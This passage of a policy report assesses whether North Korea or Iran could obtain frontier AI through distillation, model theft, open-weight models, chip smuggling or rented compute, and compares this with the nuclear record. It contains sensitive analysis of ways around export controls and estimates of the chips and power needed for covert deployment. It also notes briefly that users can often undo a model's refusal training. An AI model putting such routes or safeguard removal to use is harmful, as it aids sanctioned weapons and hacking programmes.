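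American companies made three such accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, as Lawfare reported. The largest figures came in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The secondary account *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives a breakdown:

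- MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot AI had more than 3.4 million, about reasoning, tools and coding.
- DeepSeek had more than 150,000, about reasoning.

The American government then made the same accusation. A White House memo in April said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies. It alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies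 called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

China's embassy in Washington denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar, but it did not address the account numbers. Some observers outside China also have doubts, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The American companies compete with the firms they accuse, but they also hold the records of who used their services, so their broad claim that the copying happened is credible. It is much less certain that Chinese progress depends on it.

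### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the leading Chinese models rely on copying. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how much Moonshot and others depend on it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes the same point about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a strong model from July 2026 whose abilities could owe more to its developers' own work than to copying.

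If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained about 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 450 times as many. Distilled answers on this scale can't replace most of a model's training. They are more useful at the end, for teaching a model that already knows a great deal to reason through problems or use tools.

Smaller experiments support this. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers rated the copies highly, but closer tests showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's style and very little of its knowledge. In 2025 a group led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford did better by copying reasoning. They trained an Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions with worked answers from Gemini. Its score on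 an American school mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, though it probably knew most of the mathematics already.

Low training compute is weak evidence that a developer copied another model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and that the model came close to GPT-5's overall score five months later. Distillation could explain part of that, but so could better training methods, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of chips was holding China back, according to Transformer. Chips would matter much less if copying could close the whole gap.

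North Korea or Iran could distil a model, probably by starting with an open-weight one and training it on answers copied from a leading model. Their known use of American models is far smaller than the use Anthropic described, though North Korea has the experience to run thousands of false accounts. But neither state has much reason to distil a model itself, because the accused Chinese companies have already done this and publish many of the resulting models.

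### How far behind are the free models?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index. The one-month difference is small for such a rough measure, so open models may not be falling further behind.

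The lag on hacking matters more for North Korea. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured it in July 2026 for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI first gave each model 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

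AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at the time. One attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The simulation had no defenders, so success in it would not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

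Together, the results give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the models AISI tested in 2025. But the tests came too early to show whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Later evidence suggests the gap has not narrowed much further. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

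Even so, GLM-5.3 is already useful to an attacker. Epoch's researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

A state can also run an open-weight model as privately as a stolen one, and AISI found that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

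### How long would a stolen model stay ahead?

The average lag understates how long a stolen model would stay ahead of open ones. It compares a new open model with closed models of similar ability, some of which are quite recent. A thief would want the best closed model on the day it came out, so the useful figure is the time until an open model passes it. We can estimate that time from Epoch AI's dated scores.

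| Closed model | Released | Score | Open-weight model that passed it | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.5 | None by late May 2026 | More than 6 months |

Kimi K2.6 also passed Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that scored almost the same as GPT-5, so measured against Claude Opus 4.5 the lag was under five months. The scores have margins of error of several points, which could easily shift any of these dates by months.

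A leading model therefore probably stays ahead of free ones for about six to nine months after its release. If a thief took until three months after release to break in, copy the model and set it up, three to six months of that lead would remain. Stealing a model before its release would give a longer lead, and an intruder already inside a laboratory's network might be able to do this.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. Even a thief whose stolen model was better than the free ones might not have a stronger model than its victims, because those with access to the newest models could use them to defend themselves.

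### What the weights do not include

RAND thought that someone with stolen weights would need only two more things to misuse them. One is the computing power to run them, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a leading model. The other is the model's design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from them. If RAND is right, a state with suitable chips could use a stolen model far more easily than a stolen centrifuge design.

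To use a stolen model well, a thief would also need software that lets the model search files, run programs and recover from mistakes, and engineers to keep the whole system working. Laboratories already have both. The thief would have to build or adapt the software, but free versions of much of it exist. Kimsuky's beginners' guides to machine learning suggest that some North Korean operators would struggle with this work, though others are much more skilled.

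A stolen model also gets no updates. OpenAI had released five numbered successors to GPT-5 by April 2026, and the latest, GPT-5.5, scored 8 points higher on Epoch's index. A state that had stolen GPT-5 at its release would by then have had a model no better than a free one. To stay close to the leading models, it would have to steal a new one every few months from a laboratory that might have noticed the previous theft.

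The weights also do not contain the knowledge needed to train a successor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes this knowledge as spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, although a thief can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A state that stole this knowledge as well would still need the compute to use it. North Korea had a similar problem with its Musudan missile, which did not work reliably even though it was based on a proven foreign design.

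### Is theft worth the trouble?

Stealing a leading model is probably not worthwhile for most purposes. Surveillance, propaganda, translation and ordinary programming don't need the best model, and a government that can wait half a year can get a nearly equivalent one for free. Waiting also avoids the risk of a failed theft and of a strong American response.

Hacking is the main exception. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities, and a theft would shorten that time. The loss would matter most just after a large jump such as the one in April 2026. North Korea's hackers stole $1.46 billion from Bybit in 2025, so a few months with a much better hacking model could be worth a great deal to them. The attempt would also cost little because, as RAND points out, states reuse the tools and access they already have.

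This calculation depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service. The US government is under pressure to act against Chinese models, though Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face signed an open letter in July 2026 asking it not to restrict open weights, according to The Daily Upside. If the free releases stopped or fell further behind, a stolen model would stay ahead of them for longer, and North Korea would have a much better reason to steal one.

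## Could such a state get enough chips and electricity?

North Korea or Iran could probably get enough chips and electricity to run a strong AI model on thousands of tasks at once, but neither could plausibly train a frontier model. Running a model on that scale takes a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which a determined buyer could smuggle or rent. Training a frontier model takes 100,000 or more chips running together for months, and a power supply that satellites would probably detect.

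### Running a model

Running a large model requires at least enough memory to hold all its weights at once. Some of the strongest open-weight models have about a trillion weights. Developers can store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, with only a small loss of accuracy, so a trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, and a standard server contains eight of them, so one server can hold the whole model with about 140 GB left over.

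The free memory limits how many tasks the server can handle at once, because it stores a record of each task's text. In a design like DeepSeek's, the record for a task with 100,000 tokens takes about 7 GB, so about 20 such tasks fit. Each task behaves like a separate copy of the model, although they all share one set of weights.

The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), about a recent prosecution, reports a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Smuggled chips cost more. Three resale deals in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) work out at around $50,000 a chip, or $400,000 for an eight-chip server. On Epoch AI's assumptions for a large data centre, each chip draws up to 1.7 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling. A server then needs about 14 kilowatts, which a small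 diesel generator can supply.

| Tasks at once | Servers | Chips | Cost at smugglers' prices | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 8 | $400,000 | 14 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 50 | 400 | $20 million | 0.7 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4,000 | $200 million | 7 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | $2 billion | 70 megawatts |

North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, so running 10,000 tasks at once would cost it roughly a tenth of that amount.

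These figures are rough. A stolen closed model could be several times larger, and one with three trillion weights would need at least three servers just to load it. Longer tasks would also take more memory. But the hardware needed falls over time, because newer models do the same work with less computing. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

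### Training a model

The time a training run takes depends on the total number of calculations, the number of chips and how much useful work each chip does:

time = total operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. An H100 chip can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 145 days. Epoch AI also estimates that the training took 246 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip did more operations a second and that 100,000 chips would need about 100 days. It warns that both of its estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

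At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. Buildings, power equipment and networks would bring the total to about $5 billion if the cost per H100 were the same as at the largest data centre Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. That data centre had the computing power of 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100. The 100,000-chip cluster would draw about 140 megawatts.

North Korea has never had that much money to spare. Its hackers stole $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026, but around $2.7 billion of it was frozen. The remaining $4.7 billion or so, before launderers' fees, would roughly have paid for the chips at smugglers' prices, with nothing left for the building. The 2025 thefts would have paid for less than half of the chips. Iran earns less than $10 billion a year from oil exports under the American blockade, and would have to spend more than half of that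 on the chips and building.

South Korean government estimates put North Korea's electricity output at roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 2,850 megawatts. A 140-megawatt cluster would use 5% of that, in a country that already has frequent blackouts. Iran generates about 15 times as much. In 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that unlicensed cryptocurrency miners were using about 2,000 megawatts, enough for 14 such clusters. His government needed someone to blame for power cuts, so the number may be too high, but Iranians had clearly imported a very large number of mining machines. This is weak evidence that Iran could import advanced chips on a similar scale, because no government tried as hard to keep mining machines out.

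Matching Grok 4 would not put a state at the frontier by the end of 2026. Epoch AI says the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a frontier model at the end of 2026 would need about ten times as many operations as Grok 4. A cluster that trained it in the same time would need around 1,400 megawatts, half of North Korea's average supply. This is an extrapolation, because Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch knew of in July 2026. But companies have been building for larger runs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

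A weaker model would be much cheaper. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its late-2024 model, on 2,048 chips in about two months. That many smuggled chips would cost about $100 million and draw about three megawatts. Either state could manage that if it had the engineers, but it would be spending the money on a model like V3, which anyone can download.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

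North Korean researchers have named few chips in their papers, and those are old, so the trade into China is the best evidence of how many modern chips escape American controls. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, guessed that hundreds of banned chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI gives the central estimate as 140,000.

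Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. It got about 530,000 by adding up the known cases and adjusting for the share it thought investigators had found, with a central guess of 25%. It got about 700,000 by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each was likely to sell.

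The two results are close, but each depends on a guess about what nobody has seen. The researchers based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90% of the computing power on their list, and no court has ruled on either. Even so, the total is probably in the hundreds of thousands, because the list alone comes to almost 300,000. The largest cases are:

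- **Supermicro.** In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of this server maker and two other people. They allege that the three arranged sales of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that more than $510 million of these went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers in place of the real ones. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports.
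- **Megaspeed.** This Singapore cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks accounted for only about 86,000. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, and the company denies wrongdoing, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.
- **Earthmade Computer.** Prosecutors charged the owner of this Californian company in September 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.
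- **Hao Global.** The U.S. Department of Justice says that this Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, which would be worth about $60 million, so much of the rest probably never arrived.

Taiwan also indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

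Investigators found most of these shipments long after they had left, as with the pressure gauges at Natanz. Earthmade's owner was charged about two years after the shipments. Raj, in *Explained*, dates the Megaspeed investigation to 2024, but the US government did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026.

### What has the United States done about it?

American policy loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, but under the new rule it reviews each application separately. Congressional data show that the government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according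 to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. That is more than Epoch's central estimate of all smuggling up to the end of 2025, although the two counts use different units.

BIS brought in a stricter rule on 19 November that requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also restricts data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. The same rule deleted a control on exporting AI model weights, which BIS had never enforced, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

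Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the Megaspeed blacklisting would have little effect because it did not cover chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad.

Congress is also close to passing three chip bills. According to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, the Match Act would make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. On 3 December the last senator whose approval the bills needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.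 Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

The Chip Security Act matters most for North Korea and Iran because it would require exported chips to have some way of showing whether a buyer had diverted them. For example, measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal limits how far away it can be. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version allowed a year before the requirement began and did not require surprise inspections. Her second point is a good one, given the dummy servers. The requirement would also not affect chips already in China. A chip that its owner never connects to the internet could not answer a signal, though the lack of a reply might prompt an inspection.

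### Are North Korea and Iran harder to supply than China?

China is the easier destination for a smuggler. It has many buyers, and selling the chips inside the country is legal. Journalists found more than 70 dealers there in 2024. Anyone who knowingly sold a server to North Korea would break UN sanctions as well as American export law, and would risk losing access to the banking system. The UN ban has included machinery and electrical equipment since 2017, so it also covers servers with Chinese-made chips.

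But North Korea's buyers already live in Chinese cities and could buy from the same dealers, so it doesn't need its own route from California or Taiwan. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Two such orders would be enough for the 1,000 tasks in the table. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so 50 of them would fit on one lorry. Nvidia's largest current systems are harder to move because they come as racks that weigh nearly 1.8 tonnes. North Korea would need less than 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's estimate to run 10,000 tasks at once.

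Iran has older connections in the trade. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to breaking American export rules over sales to Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). Iranian buyers have long used traders in the United Arab Emirates, which now has large AI data centres. The American blockade stops ships, but servers are small and valuable enough to go by air or overland.

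*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes using certified distributors and approved shipping companies for the first sale of each chip. That could reduce the total number of chips that reach China, but it would probably make much less difference to a buyer who needs a few hundred and can pay double.

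Keeping the chips working would be easy for a small installation and hard for a large one. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. Meta could call Nvidia and its other suppliers, but a sanctioned state would need its own repair staff and a large stock of smuggled spares, or the run would become extremely slow. A state that only runs existing models could put up with failures, since a broken server stops only the tasks on it.

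The difference in visibility is even larger. Modern centrifuge plants use around 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each unit of separative work. Even if North Korea's machines needed four times that, running at their estimated capacity of 90,900 units a year would take only about two megawatts. A 140-megawatt training cluster would use about 70 times as much power and need a large substation. Nearly all that power would become heat, so the site would also need long rows of cooling equipment or a river to carry the heat away. Analysts already use power supplies and cooling equipment to identify suspected enrichment plants, so they would probably spot such a site, although they might mistake it for another kind of factory. Fifty servers would fit in the basement of an ordinary office block, with nothing outside to reveal them.

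An enemy could bomb any cluster that satellites can find. Building it underground might not protect it, since Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian plants under rock and concrete. It would also be difficult to get 140 megawatts of heat out of a tunnel, and an attacker could stop the work by destroying the power lines or the cooling without reaching the chips. Iran would therefore be risking billions of dollars on a cluster that might not last long enough to finish training a model. North Korea is better protected, since its artillery and nuclear weapons discourage attacks, but its electricity grid is weaker. In either country, small installations scattered among ordinary buildings would be nearly impossible to bomb.

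### Renting instead of smuggling

A state that rents chips abroad does not have to move or power them. Chinese companies rented chips this way openly for years, and much of the hardware that Megaspeed bought served Alibaba, according to NextShark. At the market price of about $2 per chip-hour reported by Epoch AI, one eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year to rent, and the 50 servers in the table would cost $7 million. Epoch estimates that the chip time for Grok 4 would have cost $490 million to rent, less than half of what North Korea stole in 2024. But no company could rent out 100,000 chips for months without knowing a good deal about the customer.

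The November rule was written for large customers. Its limit is about 750 H100s in one data centre or a linked group, and it covers companies from 22 countries, including Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the arithmetic above, 750 chips could handle almost 1,900 tasks at once, or train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about five months. American sanctions already bar American companies from selling any computing to either government. The rule's limit matters more for foreign data centres, which have less reason to look closely at a small customer.

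Data centres must now check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, and the rule covers middlemen, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. These checks work best when the customer and its parent company are real. North Korea's IT workers have used false identities to pass job interviews at hundreds of American companies, which is probably harder than opening an account with a cloud provider. A small cloud company with idle chips also has a financial reason not to ask many questions.

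Renting servers is risky for a secret programme because the provider keeps payment and network records and can close the account at any time, and police can seize the server with the stolen data still on it. North Korea's hackers might accept these risks for a single operation, just as they accept losing their ChatGPT accounts. A weapons laboratory would have more reason to own its machines.

The last option is for a friendly government to host the AI in its own data centers. Epoch estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and a thousandth of that would run 5,000 tasks at once. China could provide this without exporting any chips, and the data center would be safe from bombing. Russia has much less to offer. Chervonenkis, a supercomputer that Yandex unveiled in 2021, has about 1,600 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That would be plenty for running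 models, but Russia has its own uses for them during a war.

There is no public evidence that China or Russia runs AI models for North Korea's or Iran's weapons programmes. China has reasons to refuse, because a Chinese cloud company that did so would risk American sanctions, and North Korean hackers have stolen from Chinese companies too. Either country could also monitor the work and cut off access during a dispute, and the Kim family has spent 70 years trying to avoid that kind of dependence on Beijing or Moscow.

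## How good a guide is the nuclear record to AI?

The nuclear record is a good guide to how a determined state gets around controls, but a poor guide to what AI would be worth to that state. Most of the routes by which North Korea got the bomb and Iran came close to one are open to a state that wants AI, and some have become easier. But a crude bomb deters for decades, while the best AI model is ordinary a year later. The danger therefore depends on whether a harmful use needs the best model available or could be done with a less capable one.

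### The argument by analogy

The argument has three steps:

1. North Korea and Iran, sanctioned states with official doctrines, reached nuclear or near-nuclear capability through foreign help, illicit procurement, theft and decades of priority.
2. The same four routes exist for AI.
3. Such states will therefore reach dangerous AI.

The cases of North Korea and Iran don't show that the next such state will succeed. Iraq, Libya and Syria also had foreign help and made secret purchases, but they failed, like most bomb projects begun after 1970. Iran's leaders stopped organised weapons work in 2003, so even a state with most of the means may choose not to finish. The record does show that a poor, isolated state can build a bomb if it has engineers, funds the work for decades and avoids attack, which is a good reason to worry.

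*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In these works, Toby Ord notes that we cannot directly observe how history would have gone otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against generalising from a single case. Generalising from North Korea is especially risky, since people choose it as an example because it succeeded in building nuclear weapons.

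The four routes are also not equally open for AI. Foreign help is much easier to get. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists for years but repeatedly refused to build the country a power station, while anyone can download a strong open-weight model without asking its developer. Illicit procurement works much as it did before, through middlemen in the same Chinese cities, and could probably supply enough chips to run models on a large scale. Theft could be more useful than it was for missiles, because stolen weights are ready to run, whereas a thief with missile plans still has to do most of the work.

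Making a programme a priority for decades would help least with AI. North Korea spent some 40 years pursuing a goal that did not change, since the physics of a bomb was the same in 2006 as in 1945. The computing power behind leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, a state that took three years to collect the chips for today's best model would finish with about 1/125 of the computing power the leaders were then using. There is also no public evidence that either government is spending on AI as it spent on its nuclear programme.

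### Matching the ingredients

| Nuclear ingredient | AI counterpart | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Chips | Physical, expensive and made in few places | Chips have many lawful buyers, and neither state could make advanced ones at home |
| Bomb design | Weights | Secret information that a spy can copy | A design tells engineers what to build, while weights are the finished model |
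| Testing | Deployment | Shows whether the thing works | Seismometers around the world detect a nuclear test, but a model can run unseen |
| Foreign suppliers | Model providers | Outsiders do the hardest work | The Khan network had three known customers, while open-weight developers supply anyone |

AI chips are more like the pressure gauges that Iran bought through Shanghai than like enriched uranium, with which writers on AI policy often compare them. Lawful customers all over the world want chips, and a middleman can order them under a false name. If chips follow the same pattern as the gauges, controls will raise the price and cause delays but will seldom stop a buyer who needs only a few hundred.

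In another way, chips are easier to control than uranium. North Korea mined its own uranium and learned to build its own reactor and centrifuges, so it relied less on suppliers over time. It has no similar prospect of making its own advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay opposing the nuclear comparison, acknowledges that a few companies dominate the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia leads in designing them. The essay predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up.

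Open-weight models are roughly comparable to partly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to 60% takes 98% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Similarly, Meta had already done nearly all the training behind PersianMind, an Iranian model. A state can adapt a model that it could never have trained, much as it could finish enriching uranium that someone else had partly enriched.

### Where the comparison breaks down

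The best point in the AI Frontiers essay is that nuclear weapons stay useful for longer than AI models do. The essay calls the value of the bomb binary, because even the oldest and crudest weapon transforms a state's position. The value of AI depends on how well it performs, as it does for aircraft carriers or engines. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city centre, however much American bombs have improved, but a model that led the field in mid-2025 was no better than a free one by the following spring.

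The essay makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, because it might give its first builder a lasting advantage. In that case the bomb would be a closer comparison, but only for the country that built superintelligence first, and neither North Korea nor Iran is a candidate.

Another difference is that a thief can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place. If somebody removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, inspectors can find the shortfall by measuring what remains. The victim of a copied model may notice the intrusion or the outgoing data, but has no missing material to count. The IAEA's thresholds for plutonium and uranium have also stayed the same for decades, but PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, points out that the amount of compute that counts as significant keeps changing,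 because better algorithms do more with the same chips.

Nuclear controls also benefit from a clearer line between civilian and military use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, but sees no equivalent of that line in AI. Iran's history shows that the nuclear line is less sharp than this suggests, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Still, inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, and the significance of 60% was widely understood. No comparable measurement separates a server that writes ordinary software from one that writes malware, since the same model can do both.

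Governments also have less time to respond to AI. The North Korean and Iranian programmes took decades, so other governments had time to notice, negotiate, fail and try again. Free AI models match the hacking ability of the leading models in well under a year, which is less time than American officials took to investigate and blacklist the chip buyer Megaspeed.

### Which harms need the best model?

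If free models stay six months behind the leading ones, a state that relies on them would reach any given level of skill six months after the leaders. It would then keep that skill, because nobody can recall a published model. The state could therefore remain permanently behind and still acquire a dangerous capability, if the harm it wants to do needs only a fixed level of skill.

| Use of AI | What the state has to beat | Would an older model do? |
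|---|---|---|
| Watching and censoring its own population | Citizens with few means of resisting | Yes |
| Deceiving individuals for money or passwords | Human judgement, which changes slowly | Mostly |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Technical problems that stay the same | Yes, once models are good enough |
| Breaking into neglected computers | Software that nobody has updated | Yes, until the owners update it |
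| Breaking into well-defended networks | Defenders who may have newer models | Only for a short time |
| Fighting a modern army | An enemy that keeps improving its own systems | Probably not for long |

The table shows why North Korea's hackers could gain a lot from a model that is not the best. Their thefts often depend on deceiving one employee, and people don't become harder to fool with every new model. Software can become harder to attack, because companies can use the newest models to find and fix its weaknesses. An older model would then help only against companies that had been slow to do this, though there are usually many of them.

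The weapons row is the most worrying, because a model that could give serious help with weapons would keep that ability. How much it would help a state is uncertain. The AI Frontiers essay, written in mid-2025, called it unclear whether such risks were real or hypothetical, and noted that having more trained physicists also makes it easier for a country to get weapons of mass destruction. North Korea already employs weapons scientists and built its bomb without modern AI. A group with no specialists would probably gain more, at least from help that explains what an expert already knows.

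### Can fanatical regimes catch up?

David Althaus and colleagues think states like North Korea and Iran almost certainly cannot acquire dangerous AI. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), they define a fanatical ideology by its absolute certainty, its division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and its willingness to use any means. They name Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the only authoritarian states that fanatics clearly govern. Together, these states have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Althaus and colleagues say they are not experts on these countries. The label "fanatical" is a little too simple for North Korea and Iran, because both have bargained when it suited them, and Iran's rulers cited religion as a reason not to build a bomb.

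Althaus and colleagues think it looks "next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI from so small a base. They also argue that dogma damages science, and that Nazi Germany's bomb project failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But fanatical governments have still acquired advanced weapons, which the authors attribute to two things. Some protect a few important fields from ideology, as the Soviet Union did with its military research. Others steal from more open societies, and the authors worry that such regimes could now steal model weights.

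Both explanations partly fit North Korea, which seems to have let its missile engineers fail and try again. But they leave out willing suppliers such as A. Q. Khan, who mattered more than theft to both North Korea and Iran. The paper does discuss willing supply in the context of war. Germany gave Japan designs for rockets and jet fighters as it was losing the Second World War, and the paper suggests that the loser of a future conflict between the United States and China over AI might likewise share its models with its allies. A weaker form of this sharing already happens in peacetime, since Chinese companies publish strong models for anyone to use.

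Althaus and colleagues are very probably right that neither state will catch up, given the cost of training. But they also argue that AI could make it much harder for people to overthrow their government, and that danger doesn't require catching up. They note that totalitarian rule has rarely ended from inside. Stalin and Mao died in power, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Better surveillance would probably help Iran's government more than North Korea's, because Iran has had repeated large protests, while North Korea already controls its people so tightly that software would add less.

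### Treating chips like uranium

The best-known proposal to borrow from nuclear policy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They warn that AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would make it easier for "rogue actors", including small pariah states and terrorists, to cause a catastrophe.

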